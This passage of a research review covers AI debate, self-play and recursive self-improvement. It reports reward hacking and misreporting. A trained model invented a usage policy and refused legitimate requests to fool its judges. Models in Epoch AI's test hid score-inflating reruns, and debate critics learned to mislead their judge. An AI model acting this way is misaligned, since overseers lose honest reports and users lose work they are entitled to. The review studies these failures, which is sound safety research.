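| | DeepMind | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
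| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Problems for the starting model | Many still too hard | Mostly within reach, given enough room to reason |
| Limit on the critic | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Last speech | Critic, or generator in the version with a reply | Critic |
| Judge during training | Stable for much longer | Rejects more right answers |

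The limit on critique length is the best-supported explanation. In DeepMind's early runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to favour longer arguments, and the critic learned to exploit this. Even with a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, although the generator's accuracy stayed stable.

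The difficulty of the problems may also matter. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and suggests that this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning. If a generator is right 90% of the time, a critic that raises only true objections can win at most one debate in ten, so it has more to gain from false ones. If the generator is right 60% of the time, 40% of its solutions contain real errors, and the critic gains more from looking for them. Short limits on the generator could also have taught the critic a general-purpose complaint about missing steps, since compressed solutions often do leave steps out.

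The Qwen judge was as capable as the debaters and still began to reject more correct answers, so a weak judge cannot be the whole explanation. But it declined more slowly, which suggests that a stronger judge helps.

Speaking last cannot by itself explain the difference either. The critic also had the final word in DeepMind's main experiment, and could adapt its attack to a solution that the generator had to write in advance. But the change of sides in the last speech was possible only because the critic spoke twice. Carro and colleagues had both debaters speak at the same time, because earlier work suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second. A critic has to read the solution first, so the whole exchange can't be simultaneous, but the closing statements could be. Wells and colleagues also propose penalising the critic when the generator exposes a false objection. If the same judge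 decides whether the objection was false, a persuasive generator could get true objections dismissed.

The two experiments' results differ less than they first appear to, since the generator improved in both and DeepMind's critic also became less honest. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, and some of its objections were quibbles about wording. One prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, while another told it to argue against the generator. Critics trained with either prompt ended up behaving the same way, because both received more reward for making the judge doubt the answer.

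### Does the critic need to be honest?

The DeepMind researchers say in their post that the critic's lies mostly do not matter if the generator learns to solve problems correctly. They plan to keep only the generator's first answer when the model is in use. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side whatever the facts, so that only a very convincing solution survives.

A word limit tight enough to restrain a bluffing critic also restrains one with a real but subtle objection. Explaining a gap in a long proof may take more than 150 words, and a judge that never sees the explanation may reward the flawed proof. The generator and critic also share weights, so the model that answers users has practised misleading a judge. The experiment measured accuracy in mathematics and did not test whether this practice makes the model more deceptive elsewhere.

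It is also unclear how much the critic has to learn. When Arcadia Alignment selected among sampled arguments, an ordinary prompted critic did about as well as an optimised one. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than having no critic, and the researchers conclude that training both players is essential. The difference may come from the methods, because a generator that trains against a fixed critic for thousands of steps can learn what that critic overlooks, whereas selecting the best of ten or twenty solutions gives it little chance to do so. Both findings are tentative, since Arcadia used few questions and DeepMind's paper reports its early runs only briefly. DeepMind's early runs that allowed a draw also did no better than the baseline.

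### Persuading a judge of the truth

The critic's reward in the main experiment levelled off early. To test whether the critic lacked ability, the DeepMind researchers trained it separately on solutions from a frozen model, this time using the known answers. In one version, the critic was rewarded for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong. In the other, it was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to support right answers as well as expose wrong ones.

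The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The rewards in the two versions measure different things, so the gap between the curves has no exact meaning.

The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy or too tied to its first impression. Noise alone could be a serious obstacle. Suppose a better critique raises the chance of a correct vote from 60% to 65%. With eight votes, chance typically moves the average by about 17 percentage points in either direction, so it would take many attempts to detect the improvement. If the judge rarely departs from its first impression, better critiques might make no difference.

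The rules make the judge's task harder than it needs to be. The judge must decide whether the final answer is right, and faulty reasoning sometimes leads to a right answer, so the judge may still have to solve the problem itself after the critic exposes a flaw. Much of the theoretical appeal of debate comes from the idea that checking one disputed step is easier than solving the whole problem. If the rules rewarded sound reasoning as well as right answers, a single proven error could settle the debate, but researchers could no longer measure success by comparing final answers.

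The alternatives to debate also had problems. When the judge chose the better of two solutions to the same problem, the generator learned to exploit the judge even faster than in the baseline, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. Asking for short numbered steps lowered the generator's peak accuracy and made its accuracy decline faster.

### Tasks with no answer key

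Competition problems are convenient for measuring how well debate works because they have one right answer. Most tasks for which developers would need debate are different. The judge in these experiments could always, in principle, do the calculation itself, but it cannot calculate whether a research plan is sensible or a summary is fair, so persuasive language may influence it more on such tasks. No debate experiment discussed here has trained models on them.

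Training without a critic shows what debate would have to overcome. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow general instructions. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and taught smaller judges to imitate its scores. When the small judge scored without reasoning first, the trained model's reward rose, but its score from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. When the judge reasoned first, the trained model also scored highly with gpt-oss-120b.

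The model, which had started as Llama-3.1-8B, deceived both judges. It refused the user's request, made up a usage policy that forbade it, and added an assessment describing its own response as appropriate. The same approach also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a separate benchmark, where the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons.

A critic could have pointed out that the policy did not exist, so debate might help in a case like this. The DeepMind researchers suggest testing debate on such tasks by training with a small judge and using a stronger model, kept out of training, in place of known answers. But the refusal trick fooled two stronger models that had supplied no rewards directly, so a high score from such a model would not prove that the answers were good.

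People could check a sample of the answers, but rhetoric sways them too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one debate between language models about a detective story and chose the culprit. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style: extra length, jargon, logical fallacies, or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgement. The facts of the story stayed the same, and the manipulation helped the true accusation in some debates and the false one in others.

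On average, these styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The four styles had similar effects, but too few people saw each one to establish that it worked by itself. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one language model, so average rhetoric may have less effect. Training would apply the same kind of filter repeatedly, because it reinforces whatever changes the judge's mind.

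## How far self-play amounts to recursive self-improvement

Training can make a model better without making it better at improving itself. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) points out that repeated optimisation alone does not make improvement recursive. Self-play is partly recursive because it lets a model create its own practice, but people still design the game, the reward and the checks.

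### Three meanings of self-improvement

| | What changes during the process | What people fix in advance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers | The model's weights | Problems, reward and training method | Reinforcement learning on human problems |
| Better answers and new problems | The weights and the problems | Reward, checks and training method | Absolute Zero, SGS, SSR |
| Better training methods | The method itself | At most the overall goal | An automated AI researcher |

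Self-play usually generates new problems while the training method stays fixed. This loop can reinforce itself to some extent, because as the solver improves, the proposer can earn its reward with harder problems, which give the solver better practice.

When a method failed, researchers fixed it. For example, they told SGS's guide which flaws to penalise and limited the length of critiques in DeepMind's debates. A system that improved its own training method would have to notice and fix such problems itself.

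### The case for strong self-improvement

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea of an accelerating loop to the mathematician Irving John Good. In 1965 Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

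Wei and colleagues present SSR as a first step towards superintelligent software agents, citing as a precedent AlphaZero, which became superhuman at board games from the rules alone. They argue that agents trained on human bug reports and tests mostly learn to replay and refine what developers have already done, and that the supply of such material cannot grow indefinitely. If agents could learn from the consequences of their own actions, computing power would limit their progress rather than the supply of human data.

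Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, apply this idea to pretraining, the stage in which a language model normally learns to predict enormous amounts of human text. Their models train on no text, images or other natural data at all. Two small networks start with random weights, one as a proposer (the paper calls it the generator) and the other as a learner. Each round has four steps:

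1. The proposer writes programs in a minimal language with eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts. The language can express any computation, and every string of instructions runs, so no program fails because of a syntax error. Programs from earlier rounds and altered copies of successful ones join the batch.
2. A simulated machine runs each program and produces a sequence of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. One short program produces 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on.
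3. The learner takes one training step towards predicting each byte from the bytes before it.
4. The proposer receives a reward for each program and trains to write more programs like the successful ones.

Rewarding difficulty would fail here, because a program that outputs random bytes is very hard to predict but teaches nothing. The reward instead depends on whether an output fits what the learner has recently been learning:

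reward = |g · d|

The gradient g lists how much a small increase in each of the learner's weights would raise its prediction error on the output. The list d is the difference between the learner's weights at the halfway point of training so far and its weights now, rescaled by the optimiser's current step sizes. The dot product g · d is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Apart from the rescaling, it estimates how much the learner's error on that output has changed since the halfway point.

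Suppose the learner has two weights and d is (0.4, 0). An output with gradient (0.5, 0) scores 0.2, while one with gradient (0, 0.5) scores 0 because it depends on a weight that recent learning has not changed. An output the learner has already mastered also scores almost 0, because its gradient is near zero. Cowsik and colleagues chose this formula after trying several others at small scale, so people still did the work of improving the method.

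### A scaling law without natural data

Cowsik and colleagues tested the learner on text, images, speech, melodies, DNA and mathematical sequences. For each kind of data, they fitted a curve to the lowest prediction error L that they reached with a given amount of computing power C:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

E is the level that the error approaches as computing power grows, and α determines how quickly. If α were 0.1, ten times as much computing power would remove about 21% of the error above E. The fitted values of α were broadly similar across most kinds of data, though not DNA, and comparable to those from training directly on natural data. But E can be much higher without natural data, so a similar α does not mean the learner predicts text as well as an ordinary language model.

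Training on random programs from the same language reduced the error much more slowly than training on programs adapted to the learner. Cowsik and colleagues found arithmetic sequences among 164 million random programs, but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones. The trained proposer had produced all of these by round 512, while random sampling would probably need more than 53,000 rounds.

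The best evidence that self-play improves its own training data comes from an experiment by Cowsik and colleagues. They collected programs that the proposer generated at 16 stages of its training, up to a chosen endpoint, and trained a new learner on them. The later the endpoint, the better the new learner predicted text, audio and images. Each learner started from scratch and received the same amount of training, so the improvement must have come from the programs.

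The learner could also work out a task from examples in its input, without further training. When Cowsik and colleagues showed it sums, it needed about four examples to get the lower four binary digits right and about eight to get the upper four right.

These results come from models with fewer than 25 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model is at least 280 times larger. Human data still played a part, because Cowsik and colleagues used prediction error on text and DNA to choose training settings such as the learning rate. Self-play did worse on text and code than training on sequences from hand-designed grammars, but it did better on images, music and speech.

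### Multi-Agent Self-Supervision

*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second system, MASS, which comes closer to improving its own method. It uses one model, Qwen3.6-27B, to solve research tasks, judge the results and redesign how the model's copies work together. The method has an inner and an outer loop.

In the inner loop, the model writes a workflow for a task. The workflow gives each copy of the model a role and instructions, and specifies what information it must return and when. In a finance task, one copy might prepare data, another might look for trading signals, and a third might test them on past prices. The model runs the workflow, compares the result with the best one so far, and uses its own feedback to write the next version.

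The outer loop changes the model's weights. The model runs each task's best workflow several times and ranks the results in a tournament that it judges itself. It then trains on the records of the best runs, with the workflow removed from the prompt, so it learns to organise the work without those instructions. The new model fills all three roles in the next cycle.

After two cycles, the model's score per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times the starting model's on four research benchmarks. This ratio rises when output gets shorter as well as when quality improves, so a model with the same score and 30% less output would improve by a factor of 1.43. There is separate evidence that quality improved. On three other tasks, judged by a stronger outside model, the trained model's win rate against the original rose from 53.9% to 69.9% over the two cycles.

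The changes in the other two roles matter more for recursion. Lee and colleagues trained the model only on records of solving tasks, but its accuracy as an evaluator rose from 73% to 93%, and it found good workflows faster. Each gain could make the next cycle more productive, but two cycles are too few to show whether such gains grow or shrink. People also wrote the optimisation prompts and chose the training algorithm, so MASS improves only one part of its method, how it organises the work that becomes training data.

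### What a closed loop cannot learn

Cowsik and colleagues accept that their approach has a basic limit. They distinguish universal structure, such as repetition and nesting, from contingent information, which includes facts about a particular world. In their proposed formula, each reduces prediction error separately:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

N is the size of the model, D_c is the amount of contingent information available to it, and D_u is the amount of universal structure. A learner can discover from programs that sequences often repeat, but it can't learn from them who won an election. Self-play can therefore increase D_u for as long as computing power lasts, but it leaves D_c unchanged, so the term B/D_c^β never shrinks.

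Wei and colleagues illustrate the same limit with a person who can learn only by using a Python interpreter, as Absolute Zero does. This person can find out what any piece of Python does by running it. They could learn that dividing −7 by 2 with Python's whole-number division gives −4, or that sorting a list leaves equal items in their original order. With enough time, they could learn every detail of the language.

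Suppose the person then wonders how a particular bank's software rounds a fraction of a penny. They could write one program that rounds up and another that rounds down, and the interpreter would run both. The output wouldn't show which rule the bank uses, because somebody chose that rule outside Python. Real codebases contain many such decisions, and Wei and colleagues argue that nobody could infer them from the language alone.

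Chess does not have this problem, since its rules determine everything a player needs to know. The argument is also narrower than it might seem, because a closed loop can still produce new skill and, in mathematics, new theorems. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet AlphaZero needed an enormous amount of play to work out what follows from them. Language models also start with a large store of human knowledge, which practice can teach them to use better.

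SSR brings in outside material by training in real repositories. Wei and colleagues also cite SPICE, a self-play method that draws on a collection of documents and beat methods without such material. But people wrote the repositories and documents, so both methods give up some of the independence from human work that makes AlphaZero an attractive example to follow. Raw code is at least far more plentiful than bug reports with reliable tests.

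An agent could also collect new facts by running experiments. The pace of improvement would then depend on the experiments as well as on the model. Lee and colleagues give the example of nuclear fusion, where simulating the plasma for a single study can take more than 120 million processor-hours.

### The ceiling set by the verifier or judge

A self-play loop can improve only in ways that its reward detects, even with access to all the relevant facts. Lean leaves much room for improvement because it can check proofs that are far harder than any that current models write, but its checks don't distinguish important theorems from trivial ones. SGS needed a guide to make that distinction, and its fitted learning curve still levelled off.

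A judge usually sets a lower ceiling on improvement. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind researchers propose that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. In their experiments, every generator trained without a critic learned to fool its judge. A more capable judge should therefore delay the problem without removing it.

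Letting the judge improve along with the model, as MASS is meant to do, would raise the limit on how far the model can improve. Lee and colleagues recognise a danger in this, because a model's answers, evaluations and corrections all draw on the same learned beliefs. If one of those beliefs is false, the model's feedback can reinforce the mistake.

Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound turns into a howl. Salvaggio argues that copies of one model lack the variety that useful recursion would need, so they converge on the same ideas. The comparison fits the runs in which Absolute Zero collapsed without a gate. It fits the gated runs less well, since those models improved and then levelled off. The survey concludes, more moderately, that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next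 ones, but that nobody has yet shown unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### Can models invent training methods?

A direct test of the third meaning would be to have a model do what the inventors of GRPO or SGS did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test, built by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for the later stages of language-model training that would beat a strong baseline. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

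On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and excluded improvements outside the task's scope. Even that small gain seems to have come from techniques GPT-5.6 Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models inflated their reported results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above their average, even if the method has no effect. Both models' reasoning showed that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described some of them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". GPT-5.6 Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable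 5 gave them only a brief mention.

Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so Owen and Bye could use them to test whether a model can implement an idea separately from whether it can invent one. Knowing the idea was not enough to reproduce its full benefit. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments.

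The test covers one invention, and other results are more favourable to the models. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, researchers asked several models to beat the human record for the fastest training of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Fable found a technique that cut the time from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds, although it also gamed the task so much that people had to regrade its work. OpenAI has used GPT-5.6 Sol to train a smaller model, Luna. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol needed only a brief prompt to find training configurations, select GPUs and run the training script. This is substantial engineering, but it doesn't require inventing a method.

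Models may already speed up AI research even if they cannot conduct all of it. Salvaggio reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they would previously have risen in two. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic had commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), adds that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. A result from October may therefore soon be out of date. This kind of recursion, though, involves the work of a whole laboratory, and self-play is only one of the methods that its people and models might improve.

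### When each generation judges the next

Safety researchers have to plan for models that help train their successors, whether or not the process accelerates. The DeepMind researchers expect developers to use current models to supply rewards for training the next generation. A single attempt at a long task can already run to millions of tokens, far too many for people to read each time a reward is needed. People would instead design the rules of the debate, audit samples of the results and revise the rules when they found problems.

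One model in such a chain might be an automated alignment researcher, a system that studies how to make other models behave as intended. There are no known answers to check its results against, and a false result could affect how developers train every later model. Buhl and colleagues' safety case guards against deliberate false results. Developers could use debate to train such a system because a critic can look for flaws in a study that the judge would miss. In Epoch AI's test, for example, a critic with access to the experiment logs could have pointed out the hidden reruns behind the write-ups, and a judge could have checked the list of runs without understanding the new training method.

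The DeepMind researchers see debate's main safety benefit as preventing mistakes during training from spreading into general misbehaviour. Their example is a coding agent that discovers it can alter the tests that check its work. If the judge rewards this often enough, the agent may learn more broadly that any means is acceptable if it produces the desired result. In a later generation, that agent could become the judge, and it might accept altered tests as legitimate.

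Whether errors die out or accumulate depends on how strongly one generation passes them to the next. Suppose e is the share of bad behaviour that a model both produces and fails to notice as a judge:

e in the next generation = k·e + c

Here c is the new error that each round of training adds, and k is how much of the judge's error carries over. With c at 1%, the results are:

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
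|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 1% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| k = 1.2 | 1% | 2.2% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 7.4% |

If k is below 1, the error levels off at c/(1 − k), which is 2% in the first case. But k could exceed 1, because training searches for whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Debate and human audits would lower both c and k.

The real value of k is unknown, and results from shorter loops conflict. R-Zero's labels became less accurate from round to round, while MASS's evaluator became more accurate. Shafayat and colleagues took all labels from the original model, which stops a judge's errors from feeding back into its own judgements but gives the policy unlimited time to find the fixed judge's weaknesses.

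The DeepMind researchers' plan to start with debaters that do not yet collude is also harder to carry out in a chain, because it would have to work again with every new pair.

### Varied training and reward-seeking

Even a judge that makes few mistakes may teach a model to care about the wrong thing, such as scoring well. A reward-seeking model does whatever it expects to score well, whether or not its users or developers would approve. Its behaviour looks good as long as the reward matches what they want.

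*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, that separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

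Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates divided equally among ten environments. A habit that helps in only one environment can be reinforced at most 100 times, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards could be reinforced in all 1,000 updates. With 100 environments, the maximum for the specialised habit falls to ten, while the maximum for the general one remains 1,000.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. For each tenfold drop in its starting probability, the required variety grows by roughly the same factor.

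This prediction matters for self-play because researchers add proposers and new games to make training more varied. GameSmith's game variants and SPADE's self-written environments give a model new situations that all reward it for success. If the prediction holds for these systems, the variety that prevents narrow skills could also encourage reward-seeking. Giving each environment an accurate verifier would not remove that pressure, since a reward-seeking model can also earn full reward from an accurate verifier.

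Evidence from ordinary reinforcement learning is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behavior the grader was said to reward.

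In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had less or narrower reinforcement learning than o3, in which case the framework would predict a weaker effect. The two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle this. A better test would vary only the number of environments and keep the starting model and computing power the same.
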